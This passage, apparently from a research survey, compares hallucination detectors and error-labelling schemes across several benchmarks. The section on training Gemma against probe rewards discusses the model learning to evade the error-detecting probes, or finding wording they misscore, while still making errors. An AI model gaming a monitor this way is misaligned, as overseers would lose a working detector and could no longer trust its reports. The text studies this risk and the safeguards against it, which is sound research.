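This agrees with the transfer between models that Obeso and colleagues found, but it is weak evidence on its own. The test contained only 57 first tokens, Gupta and Buscaldi ran it once, and simpler classifiers favoured Mistral. The labels came from RAGTruth, so they concern faithfulness rather than factuality. The result suggests that an outside model can do about as well as the model that wrote the text, which would help with closed models, whose hidden states outsiders can't see.

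### Using a probe to train the model

If a probe can detect errors with little compute, a developer could use its scores to train the model to make fewer. But the training might instead change the model's hidden states so that the probe misses errors the model still makes. The developer would then lose the detector as well.

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), at the interpretability company Goodfire, tried this in *Features as Rewards*. They used *reinforcement learning*, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training makes the highest-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. They trained Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, on prompts from LongFact++, and used Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Claude to check entities on the web.

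1. One probe finds the entities in Gemma's answer, and another estimates the chance that each is false.
2. When an entity looks false, Gemma chooses whether to keep it, retract it or correct it, and writes a short passage doing so.
3. A further probe judges whether the passage deals with the error. Retractions and corrections each have their own.
4. The reward is this probe's score multiplied by ratings, from the original Gemma, of how readable and relevant the passage is.

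As a safeguard, the reward probes in the third step read the hidden states of a frozen copy of the original Gemma, not those of the model being trained. As Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* explains, training can then change the text being scored, but it can't directly adjust the hidden states to increase the reward. The model could still find wording that the probes score incorrectly.

False entities fell by 58%, but most of this came from using the probes while the model was writing. Without them, the trained model made 10% fewer errors than before training. Another 35 points came from inserting corrections into the answer, which seemed to reduce errors in the rest of the text. The corrections themselves accounted for the remaining 13 points. An untrained Gemma with the same probes and inserted corrections reduced errors by about 31%.

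The modest improvement in the model alone doesn't seem to come from making fewer claims, since Gemma made about 63 checkable claims per answer both before and after training. Using the probes to compute rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, while Prasad and colleagues estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000.

The probes seem to have stayed fairly accurate after training. Before training, the probe that judges entities had an AUC of 0.94 on Gemma's answers. After training, the researchers ran it on the new model's hidden states, using a fixed threshold and entities that the other probe had found. Its precision was 0.85 to 0.88 and its recall 0.56 to 0.61. The probe still worked, but these figures aren't comparable with the earlier AUC, so it's unclear whether it had become somewhat worse.

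Prasad and colleagues tested the reward probes more directly by using them to choose the best of 32 corrections, applying them first to the original model's hidden states and then to the trained model's. The share of successful corrections was nearly the same. The comparison used a single training run, and Gemini both labeled the probes' training data and judged the results, so any bias the probes had learned from Gemini would look like success. The researchers also acknowledge that the model might still learn to evade the probes with longer training.

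Other work from 2026 is consistent with this. *Drop the Act* (2026) studies a probe that detects reasoning a model keeps writing after it has settled on an answer, not factual errors, so the comparison needs care. It reports that a frozen probe on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters still ranked such reasoning perfectly after training that used the probe's scores. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) is closer in subject, and describes a system that subtracts a penalty from the reward when a frozen detector, which reads the model's attention signals, rates an answer as likely to be false.

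*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites a broader result that a probe fitted before training stays largely reliable even when its score is the reward, as long as training can't adjust the model through the probe itself. It also cites work by Nabi in which reinforcement learning rotated the direction that a probe reads. A newly fitted probe was as accurate as before, but an old one would have been somewhat out of line with the new direction. A developer who trains on a probe's scores therefore has good reason to check the probe against fresh labels afterwards.

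## How the labelling schemes compare on real errors

Before any training begins, each way of labelling errors has already settled which errors a detector can learn about. The example sentence from the first section shows how much the schemes differ:

> Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1869, won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1903 with her husband, and read poetry at breakfast.

The comparison also includes two faults that involve no false words. An *omission* leaves out something the text should contain, such as Curie's second Nobel Prize in an answer meant to list both. *Misleading emphasis* gives a false impression using only true statements, as when a biography of Curie describes her husband's research at length and hers in half a sentence. The table shows what each scheme can record.

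| Scheme | Wrong birth year | Mixed-up prizes | Poetry at breakfast | Omission | Misleading emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion by rule (FactCC) | "1869" | The swapped word only | No | No | No |
| Insertion by a language model (FAVA) | "1869" | The changed word only | The whole remark, as unverifiable | No | Only where it includes an opinion |
| People marking spans (RAGTruth) | "1869" | Yes, with varying boundaries | Yes, as baseless | Only if they also mark the source | Only if the guidelines ask for it |
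| Search on claims (SAFE) | A false claim with no position | A false claim with no position | "Not supported", or dropped as irrelevant | No | No |
| Search on entities (LongFact++ answers) | "1869" | "Chemistry", "1903" or a longer phrase | Rarely, since it has no entity | No | No |

The first two schemes start from correct text, so they can label the error only if they can produce it. FactCC's program could write 1869 only if that year appeared in the source article. It could turn the physics prize into the chemistry prize, but it would label "Chemistry" as the error and would not record that changing the year and who shared the prize would also repair the sentence.

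To label an omission, an annotator has to mark the source and know what the text was supposed to cover. This is difficult for summaries, which leave out most of their source on purpose. Chang, Tomanek and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Hallucination and Coverage Errors in Retrieval Augmented Generation for Controversial Topics*, avoided this difficulty by choosing a task in which a model had to present every argument it received, so any missing argument was an error. Translations are also supposed to include everything in the source, and *HalOmi* (2023), a set of human-labelled translations in several languages, has labels for both omissions and hallucinations.

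Misleading emphasis is even harder to label. Splitting a text into claims removes it, because each claim is true by itself. The closest labels in Belikova and Rykov's survey are "nuanced meaning shift" and "stating opinion as fact". Both come from a dataset of dialogue summaries and apply to single statements.

### Detectors with different training, tested on the same text

SHAM-Bench (Huang and Lane, October 2026) can be used to compare several labelling schemes on errors that people marked. Its 6,461 examples cover six tasks: answering questions with a source, answering questions without one, describing structured data, writing biographies, summarising and translating. For tasks without a source, GPT-5 retrieved evidence for the detectors. About 41% of the examples come from RAGTruth, which favours detectors trained on it, so the table separates the three RAGTruth test sets from the other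 six. Each figure is the average span F1 score across one of these two groups.

| Detector | Training labels | RAGTruth sets | Other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B trained on RAGTruth | Human | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| LettuceDetect | Human | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| FAVA | Inserted by language models | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| PsiloQA | Elicited errors marked by GPT-4o | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5-mini, prompted | None | 0.56 | 0.46 |

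Outside RAGTruth, the four trained detectors score within 0.05 of one another, although their labels came from very different sources. GPT-5-mini, which was given instructions and allowed to reason but not trained as a detector, beat all four. Huang and Lane left out methods that need access to a model's internals, including probes, so there is no equivalent test of the entity labels that Obeso and colleagues made.

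The Llama model's scores drop the most outside RAGTruth, from 0.84 on its summaries and 0.87 on its questions to between 0.32 and 0.44 on the other summarisation and question sets. Some of this drop comes from the scoring, because a detector apparently gets a perfect score on an error-free response if it flags nothing. Niu and colleagues' annotators found no errors in about 70% of RAGTruth's summaries and answers, so a detector that never flagged anything would score about 0.70 on similar ones. By their own measure, their trained model's span F1 on the summaries was only 0.39.

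The scoring rule can't explain why the ranking reverses, though, because it was the same for both datasets. The Llama model beat GPT-5-mini by 0.29 on RAGTruth's summaries and lost to it by 0.06 on FaithBench's. The Llama model had learned something specific to RAGTruth, which could be the kinds of error, how often they occur, or the annotators' habits.

The PsiloQA detector failed in the opposite direction. About 96% of its training examples contained errors, and it flagged too much text as a result. A detector that marks words at random will have a precision close to the share of words that people marked, so the table compares the PsiloQA detector's precision with that share.

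| Test set | Words marked by people | PsiloQA precision | PsiloQA recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mu-SHROOM answers | 33% | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| Summaries by older systems | 47% | 0.47 | 0.89 |
| HalluEntity biographies | 23% | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| FAVABench answers | 14% | 0.16 | 0.62 |

The detector's precision was clearly better than random marking only on Mu-SHROOM, the dataset most like its training data. On the older summaries and the biographies, it did about as well as marking every word. Huang and Lane used a version built on a small encoder and scored only its final flags, so a stricter threshold might have recovered some ability to tell errors from correct text.

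### When every detector fails on the same labels

Every detector scored low on FAVABench. FAVA, whose team built the benchmark, scored 0.235, prompted GPT-5-mini scored 0.260 on the same answers, and the RAGTruth-trained Llama did best with 0.327. FAVA's training on inserted errors may have prepared it badly for natural ones, but that would not explain the other low scores. Mishra and colleagues found no errors in 30% to 40% of the benchmark's responses. If the 261 that SHAM-Bench uses are typical, a detector that flagged nothing would score between 0.30 and 0.40, about as well as the best detector or better.

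The low scores across such different methods may partly reflect problems with the test itself. FAVABench's student annotators often disagreed with each other. The detectors also used evidence that GPT-5 retrieved later, which may not match what the annotators had found on the web. FAVA's much higher original score was for whole sentences, not words.

Huang and Lane looked for bad labels more directly. Of the 10,066 spans that people had marked across SHAM-Bench, GPT-5-mini's flags overlapped 7,542, or 75%. This count is generous because one shared word is enough to count as overlap. The flags that were too long exceeded the human marks by 23 words on average. The researchers then used GPT-5.4 to classify why GPT-5-mini had missed the other 2,524 spans. It attributed 64% of the misses to labelling error, 14% to overgeneralisation, such as turning one example into a rule, and 11% to unsupported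 details.

If GPT-5.4 is right, about 1,600 of the human marks are wrong, and GPT-5-mini's recall rises from 75% to 89%. There are several reasons to doubt the figure:

- Nobody checked GPT-5.4's verdicts by hand, as the researchers acknowledge.
- The category is broad. It includes duplicate marks and stray fragments at the edge of a span, as well as text that the source really does support.
- Both models come from OpenAI. An error subtle enough to escape one may look like correct text to the other.
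- GPT-5.4 judged only the missed spans. Had it also rejected, say, 40% of the spans that GPT-5-mini found, the 64% would say more about the judge than about the labels.

Other evidence also shows that human labels are unreliable, but much of it points to a different fault. The people who re-annotated RAGTruth mostly found errors that nobody had marked, whereas GPT-5.4 classified existing marks as wrong. The clearest independent support for those classifications comes from the older summaries, which make up 31% of SHAM-Bench. These are from Maynez and colleagues' data, whose annotators often marked a whole summary as one error. The 64% figure justifies having people recheck a sample of the missed spans, but it is too weak a basis for correcting the scores.

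### The same detector on inserted and natural errors

SHAM-Bench compares detectors that differ in size and design as well as in their labels. *DetailVerifyBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a more controlled experiment, which gives the same detector both inserted and natural errors in similar text. It uses long captions for 1,000 images, including photographs, charts, film stills, posters and screenshots.

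1. Gemini 3 Pro describes each image in about 200 words.
2. Annotators correct the factual mistakes and change as little else as possible. A comparison of the two versions gives the position of each natural error.
3. A smaller Gemini model inserts new errors into the corrected captions.
4. GPT-5.2 reads the altered captions without the images and tries to spot the errors. The program removes those it catches and tells the first model why, and the cycle runs twice.

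The last step addresses a common complaint that detectors can recognise inserted errors from their odd wording. It made the inserted errors much harder to find. GPT-5.2's F1 when it could see the image fell from 0.63 to 0.43. Natural errors were still far harder, with Gemini 3 Pro scoring 0.64 on inserted errors and 0.10 on natural ones. About 37% of the original captions contained no errors, but even if each had counted as a zero, excluding them would raise the 0.10 only to 0.16.

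The gap between inserted and real errors appears within each error type, so a different mix of types doesn't explain it either. Gemini 3 Pro found 72% of the inserted colour errors but 10% of the real ones, and 63% of the inserted errors about object positions but 9% of the real ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that real errors are tied to the way the model generates a caption. Selection probably matters too, because Gemini 3 Pro made the real errors itself when given the image, while each inserted error replaces something it had described correctly. One caption mentioned a Safari icon that wasn't in the screenshot, and most models accepted it, presumably because Apple's dock usually has one.

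Wang and colleagues still argue that inserted errors are good enough for comparing models, since the F1 rankings on the two sets have a Spearman correlation of 0.86 across 15 entries. Much of that agreement comes from the gap between strong and very weak models. The same seven models rank highest on both sets, but in a different order.

| Model | F1, inserted errors | F1, real errors |
|---|---|---|
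| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 0.52 | 0.10 |

Among these seven, the correlation is only about 0.37. Their scores on real errors are so low and so close together that even their order is uncertain. The inserted errors are of little help in choosing between the leading models. Qiu and colleagues' correlation of 0.95 for text may hide a similar problem, since their models also ranged from very weak to very strong.

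Errors made by journalists show a comparable gap. Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, sorted 234 published corrections from the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, then wrote rules to imitate the common types. GPT-5.4, without web search, had a word-level F1 of 0.52 on the imitations and 0.17 on 147 real errors. The researchers kept only real errors that could be fixed by replacing a word, so the two sets were alike in form. The real errors may be harder to detect because they had already got past a reporter and an editor. One article gave a company's capital as 30 million yen instead of 35 million, and nothing in the sentence would make a reader suspicious.

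The corrections also show that people and models make different kinds of errors. Journalists confused Japanese characters that sound the same when writing names, dropped zeros, and wrote "per barrel" for "per gallon". Iwamoto and colleagues found only one such error among 620 from two sets of model answers. A newspaper that checks its own reporters' work therefore needs training data with different errors from one that checks model-generated text.

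### A smaller gap when the evidence changes

The results are much better in Chang and colleagues' study of controversial topics. A Google model received arguments for and against a proposal and had to present all of them without adding any others. The researchers made synthetic errors by editing the list of arguments and leaving the response unchanged, much as MiniCheck's procedure removes evidence for a claim. If they deleted an argument that the response used, that argument became a hallucination, and if they added one that the response didn't use, it became an omission.

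The classifier is a large language model trained on 503 examples, none of which contain natural errors. The table shows its AUC for telling faulty responses from correct ones.

| Errors in the test | Added argument | Omitted argument |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.998 | 0.986 |
| Natural, involving a whole argument | 0.953 | 0.905 |
| Natural, partial or ambiguous | 0.851 | 0.756 |

An AUC of 0.953 for whole added arguments is very good, but the near-perfect score on synthetic errors overstates how well the classifier does on real ones. It ranks a faulty response below a correct one 1 time in 500 for synthetic errors, 1 in 21 for whole added arguments and 1 in 7 for ambiguous cases. The ambiguous cases include changes such as "consensus" becoming "unanimity", which the training data didn't contain. For partly omitted arguments and other ambiguous coverage errors, counting shared words did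 better than the classifier, with an AUC of 0.834.

Adding 70 examples with natural errors to the training data had mixed effects. On whole arguments, the AUC rose from 0.905 to 0.956 for omissions but fell from 0.953 to 0.920 for additions. With so few natural examples, some of this may be chance.

Creating errors by editing the evidence doesn't guarantee that a detector will transfer well to real errors. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* used this method for two of three tasks. In one example, the source was edited to describe Elvis Presley as one of the "least well-known musicians" of the century, so that a correct reply about his fame contradicted it. Probes trained on such data did poorly on errors that Llama 2 13B made itself. The probes took that model's hidden states as input, but the synthetic examples used reference texts the model hadn't written, so the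 synthetic and real examples differed in more than their errors.

Natural hallucinations are rare in translation, so researchers have often disturbed a model to make it hallucinate more. *HalOmi* compares detectors on disturbed and ordinary output, and warns that conclusions drawn from disturbed output are unlikely to hold for ordinary output. The earlier tests showed that Obeysekara and Jayatilleke's Sinhala detector relied on the source sentence, but the errors they inserted also left traces in the English, because a detector they retrained without any Sinhala text still reached an AUC of 0.85. On real translations from eight systems, the original detector flagged between 51 and 433 of 1,485 sentences, depending on the system. These translations have no human labels, so the number of correct flags is unknown.

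### Kinds, frequency and labels

These failures have three different causes, which a little probability helps to separate. Let x be a passage together with its evidence, and let π be the share of passages that are false. The odds that x is false are

P(false | x) / P(true | x) = [P(x | false) / P(x | true)] × [π / (1 − π)]

The wrong kinds of error distort the first ratio because the detector has learned what false text looks like from unrepresentative examples. The wrong error frequency distorts the second ratio, and wrong labels change what counts as "false".

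A difference in how often passages are false is the easiest to fix. Suppose half of the training passages are false but only one in twenty is false in use, and the detector is otherwise perfectly calibrated. A score of 0.5 means even odds of being false in training, but odds of 1 to 19 in use, a probability of 5%. In use, a passage has to score 0.95 before it is as likely to be false as true. Raising the threshold corrects this completely, and the AUC doesn't change because the ranking of passages stays the same.

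FactCC, FAVA and PsiloQA all learned from text with more errors than most ordinary output contains. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke report the same mismatch for thresholds they tuned on balanced data. Human labels on ordinary output match the error frequency of the task they came from, but not of other tasks. Huang and Lane found that the RAGTruth-trained Llama flagged too little on text with denser errors, with a recall of 0.42 on the older summaries. LettuceDetect, trained on the same labels, had a recall of 0.75 there, so the error frequency in training alone doesn't determine how a detector behaves.

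Adjusting a detector's threshold cannot make up for training it on the wrong kinds of error. The problem is worst for errors generated by rules, as Goyal and Durrett showed with summaries full of invented details. Errors inserted by a language model cover more kinds, but the caption results suggest that an inserted error can be of the right type and still be too easy to detect. PsiloQA contains mainly errors of recall, and entity search misses most errors that don't involve a name, date or number. Even human labels cover only the errors that particular models make on particular tasks.

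Wrong labels are mainly a problem for schemes that use natural text. Labels for inserted errors are usually right because a program or model made the change, although a harmless synonym can be labelled as an error. Human annotators miss errors and disagree about where they end. Both kinds of search can result in a claim being labelled false only because no evidence for it was found. The audit of Claude's labels suggested that many of its "false" labels may be wrong.

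When a detector scores lower on natural errors, it can be hard to tell whether the cause is wrong labels or a different kind of error. Chang and colleagues' AUC fell from 0.998 to 0.953, which the frequency of errors can't explain. The natural errors may have been harder to detect. But mislabelling 4.5% of the responses would produce the same drop with no change in difficulty, according to the earlier formula for random label mistakes, which assumes equal numbers of faulty and correct items. When outside annotators checked a sample, their majority verdict on hallucinations differed from the researchers' labels 10% of the time.

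### When inserted errors are enough

Inserted errors work best where the possible faults are few and well defined, and where the detector has something to compare the text with. Both conditions hold for Chang and colleagues' whole arguments and for false statements in peer reviews. Lin and colleagues tested their detector on errors from two language models that had not written its training data. F1 for telling altered reviews from originals changed by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average, so the detector had learned more than the style of the model that wrote its training data.

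Invented references may be another such case, because a reference either matches a real publication or doesn't. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for programs that check citations, reports similar detection rates for synthetic and real examples. But its creators say its 108 real examples are too few to show that the two kinds are equivalent.

The method of insertion also matters, because crudely inserted errors can make a detector look perfect even if it is useless on plausible ones. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) tested detectors that measure how close an answer is in meaning to its source. Their false-positive rate was 0% when the errors were answers swapped in from other questions, and 100% on HaluEval, where ChatGPT had written plausible false answers. Belikova and Rykov class HaluEval as synthetic too, although the paper presents its errors as real.

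A detector needs natural text for setting its threshold, even if it has learned the right kinds of error. Lin and colleagues' detector caught all 20 genuine errors in 1,161 real reviews, but its false-positive rate was 22.1%. If that rate is per review, the detector also flagged about 250 sound reviews, and only 7% of its flags were right. A higher threshold might remove most of the false alarms, but choosing one requires real errors to test it on, and an editor who labelled 100 of these reviews would find only about two.
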